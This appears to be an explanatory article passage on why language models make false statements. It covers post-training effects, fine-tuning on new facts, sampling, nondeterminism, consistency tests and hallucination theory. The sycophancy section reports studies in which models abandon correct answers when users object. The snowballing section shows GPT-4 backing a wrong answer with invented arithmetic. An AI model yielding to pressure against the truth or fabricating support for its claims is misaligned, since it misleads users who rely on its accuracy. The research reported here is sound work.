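| Test | Fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| Harder competition problems (AIME 2025) | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| Multiple-choice knowledge (MMLU) | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
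| Trivia (PopQA) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |

Post-training cut wrong answers on MATH from about 35% to 13%. The trivia score ended slightly below where it began. The 32-billion-parameter model's trivia score also fell in the last stage, but it finished slightly above its starting point. The trivia score counts only right answers, so a drop could mean more wrong guesses or more abstentions.

### Fine-tuning on new facts

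Post-training can also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model. They asked it each question 170 times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classified a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on equally sized datasets containing different shares of unknown facts, and tested them on other questions.

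The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When training stopped at its best point, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had picked up few of them and they did little harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all. Across the training runs, accuracy on the test questions closely followed a straight line:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

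For an evenly mixed set, this predicts about 40.5% once the model has learned the known half, and 36.4% once it has also learned the other half. The damage is clearer in an extreme case, where Gekhman and colleagues trained one copy only on unknown facts and tested it on questions the original model had answered reliably. It got 95.6% right at the early stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. A copy trained only on well-known facts stayed above 98%.

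Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found evidence that such training causes errors because new facts seem to overwrite old ones when the names resemble each other inside the network, rather than because it teaches a general habit of answering without knowledge. They first reproduced the effect on a small Qwen model, which lost about 15 percentage points on facts it had known. Then they taught it invented facts. Learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece led to errors about real cities such as Milan, but learning the same about "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost none, even with a million new facts of this kind. An auditor could therefore find an error about Milan that post-training caused without any of its examples mentioning Milan.

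Much of the damage is avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model for departing from the predictions of its own earlier snapshot, which cut the drop to about 2 points while still letting the model learn the new facts. On ordinary instruction data, where new facts appear only incidentally, the penalty reduced the drop from 7.4 points to 1.7. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found that mixing in some known facts late in training also helps.

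### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. A common explanation is that graders like agreement, so preference training rewards it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a less obvious cause. They asked the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct 1,000 multiple-choice questions and followed each correct answer with objections such as "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake". The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training. The rate stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

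Yet the preference data contained no example of a model giving in to a wrong objection. The cause seems to be which models wrote the answers. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen answers in about half of the pairs, is 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones. Training on those pairs alone produced a sycophancy rate of 35%, and swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels reduced it to 0.6%. Removing up to 60,000 of the most suspicious pairs had only a weak effect, and someone who read the pairs one by one would probably have found nothing wrong with any of them.

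Preference training isn't the only source of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of models from five families, from base model to release. It placed a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before a multiple-choice question and measured how much the claim shifted the probabilities of the options. Every base model already shifted toward the claimed answer, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Across ten such comparisons between claims, each checked on four sets of questions, the same claim had the larger effect in the base and released models in 196 of 200 cases.

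Counting changed answers would have hidden this. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.6 and the wrong one 0.3, the right one leads by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.3), or 0.69. A claim that reduces this lead by 1 changes the answer. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, the lead is 2.89, and the same shift leaves the answer unchanged. Post-training made the typical lead 2 to 20 times as large, mostly without a matching gain in accuracy, which also matters for how far to trust a model's confidence. Released models therefore changed fewer answers even when the claim influenced them just as much.

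The pattern was different when the user objected after the model had answered. The three base models that Yao and colleagues could test mostly kept their correct answers when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Released models gave up more than half of the answers they had held least firmly, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. Models yielded more often when the user named an alternative. Post-trained models followed "I think the answer is X" on 12–52% of questions when it came before the question, and on 61–100% when it came as a reply. In the Tülu 3 family, models yielded most after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training then reduced the effect. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

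Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied 741 versions from 30 model lineages and reached a partly different conclusion. They used short moral stories, such as one in which someone puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, then had the user either disagree or make a neutral remark. They measured how much more often the model dropped the verdict after disagreement than after a neutral remark. In most lineages this tendency was present before post-training, which then raised or lowered it by a median of 0.11. In the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 during midtraining, soon after the training data began to include text with instructions.

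The two studies may disagree about base models because their methods differ. Yao and colleagues tested the models' own correct answers, while Huang and Cai supplied the moral verdicts they tested, which the models may have been unlikely to keep. Some models called "base models", such as Olmo 3, have already been trained on many examples of assistant behavior. Both studies used short, fixed answer formats and didn't test long conversations.

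Huang and Cai found that models built from the same base often yield on different questions, which is their most useful result for an audit. They used earlier or related models to predict which fifth of the questions the released 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 would yield on most. Predictions from the version just after its preference training were 90% correct, compared with 50% for those from a different assistant built on the same base. Testing one assistant is therefore a poor substitute for testing another, even if they share most of their training.

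None of this shows that sycophancy is steadily getting worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages about decisions to 54 models from eight companies and counted the arguments for and against what the user was inclined to do. Every model gave more arguments in favor. Among models released since 2024, this imbalance grew only slightly with newer releases, and the increase could easily be chance (p = 0.136). The study measured one-sided arguments in a first reply, so it is weak evidence about whether newer models give up correct answers under pressure. In a separate experiment with 1,500 people, advice from a sycophantic chatbot still moved people's choices away from their initial leanings on average, apparently because it also contained useful information.

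### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also use post-training to reduce false statements directly. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* reports significant advances in reducing hallucinations and sycophancy, although ChatGPT was running GPT-5 when it invented a meaning for PGGB. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) show how a small change to the reward can help. If a right answer scores +1 and everything else scores −1, abstaining is scored the same as being wrong, so guessing is better whenever the guess has any chance of being right. Wei and colleagues instead gave abstentions 0. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which beats abstaining only if p is above one half.

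They trained Llama 3.1 8B with each reward and tested it without search on four sets of factual questions, with these average results:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Abstaining scored 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

The ordinary reward raised accuracy by about five points but also raised false answers by ten points. The three-way reward removed more than half of the false answers and lowered accuracy by only about one point. When the model also received retrieved documents, the three-way reward cut false answers on one of the sets from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%.

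*KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed reward with three levels, for correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers, can lead a model to keep abstaining. Early in training, many groups of sampled responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and in those groups abstaining always scores above the average. The model may then stop attempting questions that it could have learned to answer correctly.

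## How is an answer produced token by token, and why does it vary?

The parameters stay fixed after post-training, so in principle the same context always produces the same logits. Even so, a chatbot often answers the same question differently. Most of this variation comes from a random draw that software makes for every token. The rest comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, which can change an answer even when the random draw is switched off.

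### One step of generation

Suppose the context ends with "PGGB stands for" and only three tokens have a realistic chance of coming next. "Polynomial" has a logit of 2, "Perfect" has 1, and "Pan", which would begin the correct "PanGenome Graph Builder", has 0. (The numbers are made up.) The formula that turns logits into probabilities is called softmax. With the temperature T included, it reads:

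P(token) = exp(logit ÷ T) ÷ (the sum of exp(logit ÷ T) over all tokens)

At temperature 1 the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, and dividing each by the total gives the probabilities. At temperature 0.5 the logits double to 4, 2 and 0 before the same calculation, and at temperature 2 they halve:

| Next token | Logit | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
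|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| Perfect | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| Pan | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Temperature widens or narrows the gaps between logits but never changes their order. A lower temperature therefore makes the highest-scoring token more likely, whether or not it is correct. In this example, the correct token is not the highest-scoring one, so lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts its probability from 9% to 1.6%.

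Many systems also discard improbable tokens before the draw. In a vocabulary of 200,000, thousands of poor candidates can each have a tiny probability, but together these can add up to a real risk of picking one. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, ranks the tokens by probability and keeps only the top ones needed to reach a combined probability of p. With a cutoff of 0.9 at temperature 1, "Polynomial" alone falls short at 0.665, and adding "Perfect" brings the total to 0.910. The software keeps these two, drops "Pan" and rescales the remaining probabilities to 0.731 and 0.269. No number of repeats would then produce an answer that begins with the correct word.

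The software now generates a random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.731 selects "Polynomial" and a higher one selects "Perfect". The software appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again. The keys and values of earlier tokens stay in memory, so only the new token goes through the layers. The loop ends when the software draws a stop token or the text reaches a length limit. The stop token is a special vocabulary entry that post-training teaches the model to produce at the end of an answer.

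Two independent draws from the full three-token distribution give the same token 51% of the time at temperature 1 and 77% at temperature 0.5. If an answer contained ten choices with these probabilities, two runs would match on all ten only about 0.1% of the time at temperature 1 and 7% at temperature 0.5. The token at most positions is much more predictable, as with "Darwin" after "Charles", so differences between answers tend to begin at a few positions.

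A company can repeat the random draws because the numbers come from a formula whose starting value, the seed, determines the whole series. An auditor with the seed, the settings, the full context and the model version could in theory reproduce an answer token for token, provided the logits also come out the same.

### Errors that stay in the context

The model can't take back an early mistake, which *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) describes as the main structural weakness of token-by-token generation. Once an answer about PGGB begins with "Polynomial", the words that follow have to fit it, and "Gaussian" and "Gradient" fit well.

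In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed how much this could reduce the accuracy of the chatbots of the time. They put 1,500 yes-or-no questions to GPT-4 and to ChatGPT, which then ran GPT-3.5. A third of the questions asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time and ChatGPT 98%. ChatGPT got 40% of these answers right and GPT-4 only 17%.

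The models then supported their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but that product is 9685. In a separate conversation, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Across all three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when asked about them in a new conversation, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. Zhang and colleagues call such claims snowballed hallucinations, and conclude that many occurred because the model had committed to its first word, not because it lacked the knowledge. Since "No" is the right answer to a question about a false claim, a model that leans toward "No" would also do well on this check, and the percentages may overstate the models' knowledge.

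The first word was often wrong because the network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many successive calculations it can do before it produces a token. Testing a large number for primality, or following a chain of flights, can take more steps than that. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, the model wrote its reasoning first, and each token could build on the ones before. Errors on the senator questions disappeared, and error rates fell to at most 10% for primes and 30% for flights. But about 95% of the remaining failures contained a snowballed claim, now caused by a mistake in the reasoning. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. Top-p sampling wouldn't help either, because it narrows the choice of first token, making an immediate "Yes" or "No" more likely.

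Current models often write a long chain of thought before answering, so they seldom have to commit to an answer at the first token. The tendency of earlier mistakes to lead to new ones has been more persistent. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the knowledge and the plan for a long task, so that the models only had to carry it out. The models made more errors when the context already contained their own errors from earlier turns. Using a larger model didn't reduce this effect, but letting the model reason did.

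*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for how such an effect could grow:

error rate at step t = base error rate × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

Here c measures how strongly past errors raise the risk of new ones. With a base rate of 1% and c = 0.05, the error rate at step 50 would be about 11%. Nobody has fitted c to data, so the formula shows only how a small effect at each step could become a large one.

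### Correcting an error

A model can't delete a token it has written, but it can write "Wait, that's not right" and continue from a corrected version. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) argues that such self-correction helps only when something concrete supports it, such as a retrieved fact or a tool's output. It cites Huang and colleagues, who found that without an outside signal, models often can't reliably correct their reasoning and may make their answers worse.

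Revision can lower a model's accuracy. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When asked to reconsider, it fixes 8 of its 20 wrong answers (40%) but changes 16 of its 80 right answers to wrong ones (20%), so its score falls to 72. Revision helps only if the model can tell its wrong answers from its right ones well enough, and the models that gave up correct answers when Yao and colleagues asked "Are you sure?" often couldn't.

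Newer methods try to teach models to correct their own mistakes, or build self-correction into the software. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model to prefer correct reasoning steps, then trains it to write a special step that flags the previous one as wrong and to follow that with a corrected version of the wrong step.

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) has the model write its reasoning as separate thoughts and locate the faulty one. Software then goes back to the last correct thought and samples a new continuation from there. The researchers tested this method on eight models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters, using six sets of reasoning problems. With an outside checker that correctly marked each answer right or wrong, the method improved results by 20–40% over ordinary step-by-step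 reasoning. It still produced a net gain when the model checked its own answers.

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* proposes a similar method, which erases segments where the model seems uncertain and samples them again. Erasing has an advantage over writing "Wait" because it removes the faulty text from the context. Sinha and colleagues found that faulty text left in the context leads to further errors. But erasing also makes an audit harder, because the discarded attempts don't appear in the finished answer and an auditor can learn about them only if the company kept a log.

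### Must errors compound?

According to a well-known argument that accounts only for snowballing, long answers are almost certain to go wrong. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to a 2023 post by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks. If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the probability that a 100-token answer is entirely right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37. For 500 tokens, the probability is below 1%.

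This calculation assumes that all tokens are equally risky, that errors occur independently and that one error spoils the answer for good. Arbuzov and colleagues dispute the equal risk. They cite a measurement by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended noticeably on distant context. Grammar and the nearby words largely settle the rest. The formula then needs two error rates, one for the k key tokens and one for all the others:

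P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

If only the 9 key tokens in a 100-token answer can be wrong, each with a 1% error rate, the probability of a correct answer is 0.91, compared with 0.37 if all 100 tokens carry that risk. But if the share of key tokens stays at 9%, a 1,000-token answer has 90 of them, and the probability falls to 0.40. Key tokens are probably also harder than average, and at a 5% error rate the probability for the 100-token answer would be 0.63. To avoid this decay with length, the number of key tokens has to grow more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues think it does, but they acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula together on one benchmark.

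Whether accuracy falls with length seems to depend on the task. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) argues that accuracy falls with the number of hard decisions, however many tokens surround them. Multiplying long numbers requires a hard decision at nearly every step, and accuracy collapses as the numbers get longer. Finding a single fact in a text requires few such decisions, and in one test most models did well on texts of up to 4,000 tokens.

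Errors in a model's output aren't independent, as critics of LeCun's argument often point out, and this dependence can lower accuracy on long outputs as well as raise it. *LongProc* (2025) tested models on long procedures, such as tracing a path through a network. It used each model's accuracy at 1,000 and 2,000 tokens to calculate what a constant error rate would imply for longer outputs. Actual accuracy was generally lower, except for Gemini 1.5 Pro on two of the tasks. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar "accuracy cliff" on repetitive tasks, where errors accumulated faster than independent errors would. The formula behind LeCun's argument generally overestimated accuracy on the tasks in both studies.

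LeCun's argument depends most on the assumption that errors are permanent. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error into sound reasoning, and each later step has a 20% chance of correcting it. The probability that the reasoning is sound then settles at 0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, and stays there as the text gets longer. If the chance of correction is only 1%, the probability falls toward 50%. With no correction, it falls toward zero, as LeCun predicts.

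Recent mathematics shows that long chains of reasoning can succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, mentions AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Such work takes far more than 100 tokens, but it also involves a proof checker, a program that rejects any invalid step. The checker gave the models the kind of outside signal that makes correction reliable.

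Lower error rates help too. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a model has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 0.5%, it has the same chance of completing 138. Sinha and colleagues stress that a gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a short test can greatly lengthen the tasks a model completes. Errors therefore don't have to compound, but when a long answer isn't checked with a program or against a document along the way, each additional hard decision is a reason to trust the whole answer a little less.

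### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee the same answer

The softmax formula can't use a temperature of 0 because it divides by the temperature. Software instead treats the setting as an instruction to always take the token with the highest logit, a method called greedy decoding. This removes the random draw, so identical questions should get identical answers. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which compared models with people on made-up words, notes that models running on cloud services vary from run to run even at temperature 0. Horace He explains why in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025.

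The problem arises because computers round numbers as they add them. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and must add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Real machines use binary numbers and usually keep more digits, but the order of addition affects their results in the same way. Each logit depends on a very large number of such additions.

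Rounding alone doesn't explain the variation, because a program that always adds in the same order always makes the same rounding errors. The cause also isn't the unpredictable order in which a graphics processor's many cores might finish, although this is a common explanation. In a test reported by He, repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time. The operations that a language model normally uses to compute logits also give identical results when repeated on the same input.

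The order of addition changes with the number of requests a server processes together in a batch. In a large batch, each core has enough work to add up its own set of numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split a single sum among several cores and combine their partial results, which changes the order of addition and the rounding. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. The number of other people's requests can therefore affect an answer, although the text of those requests doesn't leak into it.

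He tested this on Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The runs produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. For the birthplace, 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

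The model must have given the two continuations in this split nearly the same probability, because rounding differences are so small that they can change a greedy choice only when the two highest logits are almost equal. Rounding favored "Queens" in most runs, so the split does not show that the model was 99% sure of it. Both continuations are true here, since Queens is part of New York City, but a near-tie can also occur between two dates or two names. Once runs choose different tokens, their contexts differ and the rest of their answers can diverge further.

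The fix is to make the software add in the same order whatever the size of the batch. With this change, all 1,000 runs produced the same text, but the software runs slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts. The first repeatable version took 55 seconds, and an improved one took 42, about 60% longer than the standard software. He had put little work into making it faster, so the gap could shrink. But a company that serves millions of users has little reason to accept even a modest slowdown for repeatability that few of them ask for.

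An exact repeat also requires the same hardware and software. He notes that a different graphics processor or software version can give different results, so an auditor would need a record of both. If the company has saved an answer's tokens, though, the auditor doesn't have to generate it again. The auditor can run the model on the saved text to compute each token's probability, with only small rounding differences. These probabilities would show whether the model could plausibly have written the answer.

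### Consistency across repeats and rewordings

Most users care whether the substance of an answer, rather than its exact wording, stays the same when they ask again or rephrase the question. *Humanity's First Exam*, the benchmark that Kelly and colleagues released on 24 November 2026, measures this with 544 easy questions about text and images. One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter in each word. The questions form 136 families of four. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each family has one original question and three variants with different wording, objects or layout.

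The best five of 18 models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in several attempts was enough. When every variant and every repeat had to be correct, their average fell to 85.8% of question families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time was 80 percentage points.

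Errors do compound here, because one wrong answer fails the whole family of questions. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four questions in a row right only 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of the time. A company that runs the model on thousands of invoices therefore has to plan for failures, even though a user who asks one question has a 97% chance of getting a right answer.

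The exam probably makes models look less reliable than they are on most easy questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. Misread images also account for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The results therefore give only limited information about how often a model would change its answer to a plain factual question.

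On questions of opinion, a model's average answer is steadier than its single answers, so asking repeatedly gives a better picture of its general leanings. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly asked eight models whether they endorsed each of 119 positions. On average, a model disagreed with its own earlier answers 13% of the time and with other models' answers 22% of the time. Self-disagreement ranged from 5% for Claude Opus 5 to 21% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers also reworded an 18-item questionnaire and gave it to each model ten times. The models' average scores barely moved, with a correlation of 0.99 between the two versions.

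Answers to mathematics problems can vary more. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) describes a hard problem about complex numbers that Qwen3-8B answered correctly with option E. On seven rewordings with the same meaning, the model chose E twice and A three times, and gave no valid answer to the other two. Of the 21 pairs of these replies, only 4 agree. An auditor who saw only the original exchange would see a correct answer and no sign that rewording the problem could change it. Repeated samples like these can also be used to measure the model's uncertainty.

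Stable answers can still be wrong. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, asked eight open models to list the rules and conditions in sets of written instructions, repeating each request two to five times. Many items had explicit labels that the model only had to copy. Even so, the lists didn't all match in 72% of the combinations of model and instructions. The larger of two Mistral models was slightly more consistent than the smaller one, with an average overlap between lists of 0.80 against 0.77, but it found only 84% of the labeled items, while the smaller model found 94%.

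### Retired models

All of these tests require that the model still be available. Sarkar took the measurements through one commercial service between 30 May and 11 June 2026, then tried every model again on 17 August. By then the service had withdrawn ten of the fifteen models named in the study, in two groups on 16 June and 15 July. The ten included four of the eight models in the main comparison, so nobody can rerun the study as Sarkar designed it.

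The eight models in the main comparison were open, so someone with enough hardware may still be able to run published copies of the four that the service withdrew. The results could differ slightly, because the service's software and settings would be hard to match. A closed model has no published copies to run. Sarkar cites an earlier case where OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-003, and researchers could no longer resubmit the prompts from their own published study.

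A model can also change while its name stays the same. Sarkar requested models by name and could not verify which parameters produced the replies. To an outside user, an unannounced update would look just like ordinary variation between runs. Sarkar could still recheck much of the analysis because the study had saved 293 complete outputs. Sarkar recommends that researchers keep every raw output and date every measurement, and these records may be all an auditor can examine months after an answer was given.

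## Why does training on text lead to plausible false statements?

Some of a model's false statements repeat errors on the web. But Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that a base model would still make false statements if every page in its training data were accurate. Spelling and grammar follow rules that millions of sentences illustrate, so a model can learn them and apply them to new sentences. But no rule connects a person's name with their birthday. A model that has never seen someone's birthday can still learn how birthdays are written, and then produce a plausible but wrong date.

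Chatbots also give plausible but false dissertation titles. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek gave a title about algebraic methods, and Meta's Llama gave one about algorithms that learn and play games. All three titles suit a computer scientist in Kalai's field, and each came with a well-known university and a year, but none of the titles or years was right.

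### The "is it valid?" problem

The mathematical argument compares writing true statements with recognizing them. It assumes that there is a finite set of plausible texts, that each is either valid or an error, and that the training data contain only valid ones. In the recognition task, each text has a 50% chance of being drawn from the same source as the training data, in which case the correct label is "valid". Otherwise, it is picked at random from the possible errors, and the correct label is "error".

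Any language model can be used to classify texts as "valid" or "error", because it assigns a probability to every text. Texts with a probability above 1 ÷ (number of possible errors) count as "valid", and the rest count as "error".

Suppose each text states the birthday of one of 1,000 people, and each person appears equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones, so the cutoff is 1/364,000. The training data cover 800 of the people, and the model gives each of those true statements the right probability, 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, the data don't indicate the date, so the model spreads 1/1,000 evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365,000, just below the cutoff.

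This model correctly labels all the false statements and the 800 true ones it has seen, but it labels the 200 unseen true statements as errors. True statements come up in half the rounds and a fifth of them are unseen, so its misclassification rate is 10%. When the same model writes statements, 20% of them concern the 200 unfamiliar people, and 364 out of 365 of those are false. Its error rate is therefore 19.9%, just under twice the misclassification rate.

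Theorem 1 makes this relationship general:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (number of valid texts ÷ number of errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts above the cutoff and the share of real text they account for. In the example both are 80%, so δ is zero. The middle term is 1,000 ÷ 364,000, or about 0.003, and the theorem gives a minimum error rate of 19.7%.

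The proof has a separate case for each of the two ways to mislabel a text. If there are E possible errors, any particular false text appears in the task with probability 1/(2E). A false text gets the label "valid" only if the model writes it with a probability above 1/E, so each false text mislabeled this way adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the misclassification rate.

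If valid texts below the cutoff make up 20% of real text, they add 10 percentage points to the misclassification rate, since real text appears in half the rounds. If δ is zero, the model also gives 20% of its probability to texts below the cutoff. Valid texts can account for only a little of this, because there are few of them and each gets at most 1/E. Almost all of the 20% must therefore go to false texts, which is again about twice the 10 points added to the misclassification rate.

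### Why δ should be small after pretraining

The theorem is consistent with the existence of models that never make an error. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Kalai at MIT, gives the example of a model that always answers "I don't know". This model mislabels nearly every true statement, so twice its misclassification rate is close to 1. But δ is also close to 1, because the model puts all its probability on a sentence that makes up little of real text. The minimum error rate is therefore about zero.

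In the birthday example, a model could also avoid errors by repeating only the 800 statements it has seen. It would give 100% of its probability to statements that make up 80% of real text, so δ would be 0.2 and the theorem would again not imply any errors.

Pretraining discourages both solutions because it rewards a close match to real text. Let M be the model's total probability for the texts above the cutoff and R their share of real text, so that δ is the difference between M and R. If software multiplies the probabilities of these texts by 1 + α and rescales everything to add up to one, the average loss changes by:

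change in loss = ln(1 + α × M) − R × ln(1 + α)

For a tiny α, this is about α × (M − R). So whenever M and R differ, a small adjustment in the right direction lowers the loss. A model that training can't improve in this way must therefore have a δ of zero. The model that only repeats what it has seen gives a probability of zero to a fifth of real text, so its loss is infinite.

The argument applies to the average loss on all text from the source. A model could do well on its training data by memorizing it and still be miscalibrated on new text, so δ is worth measuring. Kalai and colleagues note that an auditor can estimate δ by comparing the share of real texts that score above the cutoff with the share of the model's texts that do. The estimate requires knowing the number of possible errors, which is 364 for a birthday but can't be counted for an open-ended essay. There is some evidence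 that base models are calibrated in practice. OpenAI found that GPT-4's stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

### The singleton rate

In the birthday example, 20% of the text was about people missing from the training data. A developer can't look up what is missing, but can estimate how much is missing with a method devised by Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 1,000 birds and 50 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 5%. For training data, the corresponding number is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples.

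Theorem 3 uses this rate to set a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts. Each question has one right answer, chosen at random, so knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with another's. The training examples either give the right answer or abstain. For N examples, any training method produces a model that satisfies the following with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2 ÷ (wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

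With a singleton rate of 0.2, 364 wrong dates per person and a δ of zero, the second term is about 0.005 and the results are:

| Training examples (N) | Correction for N | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.903 | None |
| 1 million | 0.118 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |

With 10,000 examples, the correction is larger than the singleton rate, so the theorem sets no minimum error rate. The common summary that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucinations is therefore approximately right only for very large datasets. Country capitals appear often in training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and the theorem doesn't imply any errors about them, whatever the dataset's size.

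The proof relies on the fact that training can't depend on an answer that never appears in the data, so we can treat the right answers to unseen questions as if they were chosen at random after training. No matter how the model has labeled the 365 dates, it will on average be wrong half the time on such a question. If unseen questions make up 20% of the text, they add at least 10% to the misclassification rate on average, and Theorem 1 doubles this to 20%.

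The number of singletons, facts that appear only once in the training data, indicates how many facts are missing from the data altogether, not which facts a model will get wrong. In the supplement to their paper, Kalai and colleagues describe a training method that stores every answer that appears in the training data and guesses only on the rest. With 100 million birthday examples, its error rate would be at most about 0.201, and a calibrated model can't do much better. Real models usually need many examples of a fact before they can recall it, so they can get singletons wrong too.

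Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because Theorem 3 already allows for such examples. A calibrated model learns from them how often people write "I don't know" about a birthday. But those people were describing gaps in their own knowledge, and the model's gaps may be quite different.

### An empirical test

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on models simple enough to control completely. They took films from the database IMDb, described each by actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year, and varied how often each description appeared. They then trained models on 10,000 descriptions at a time to predict each entry only from the one before it. As the share of facts that appeared exactly once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Miscalibration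 also rose, which helps explain why the hallucination rate didn't reach 100%. They checked whether these quantities moved together as the theory implies, but didn't test the exact inequality.

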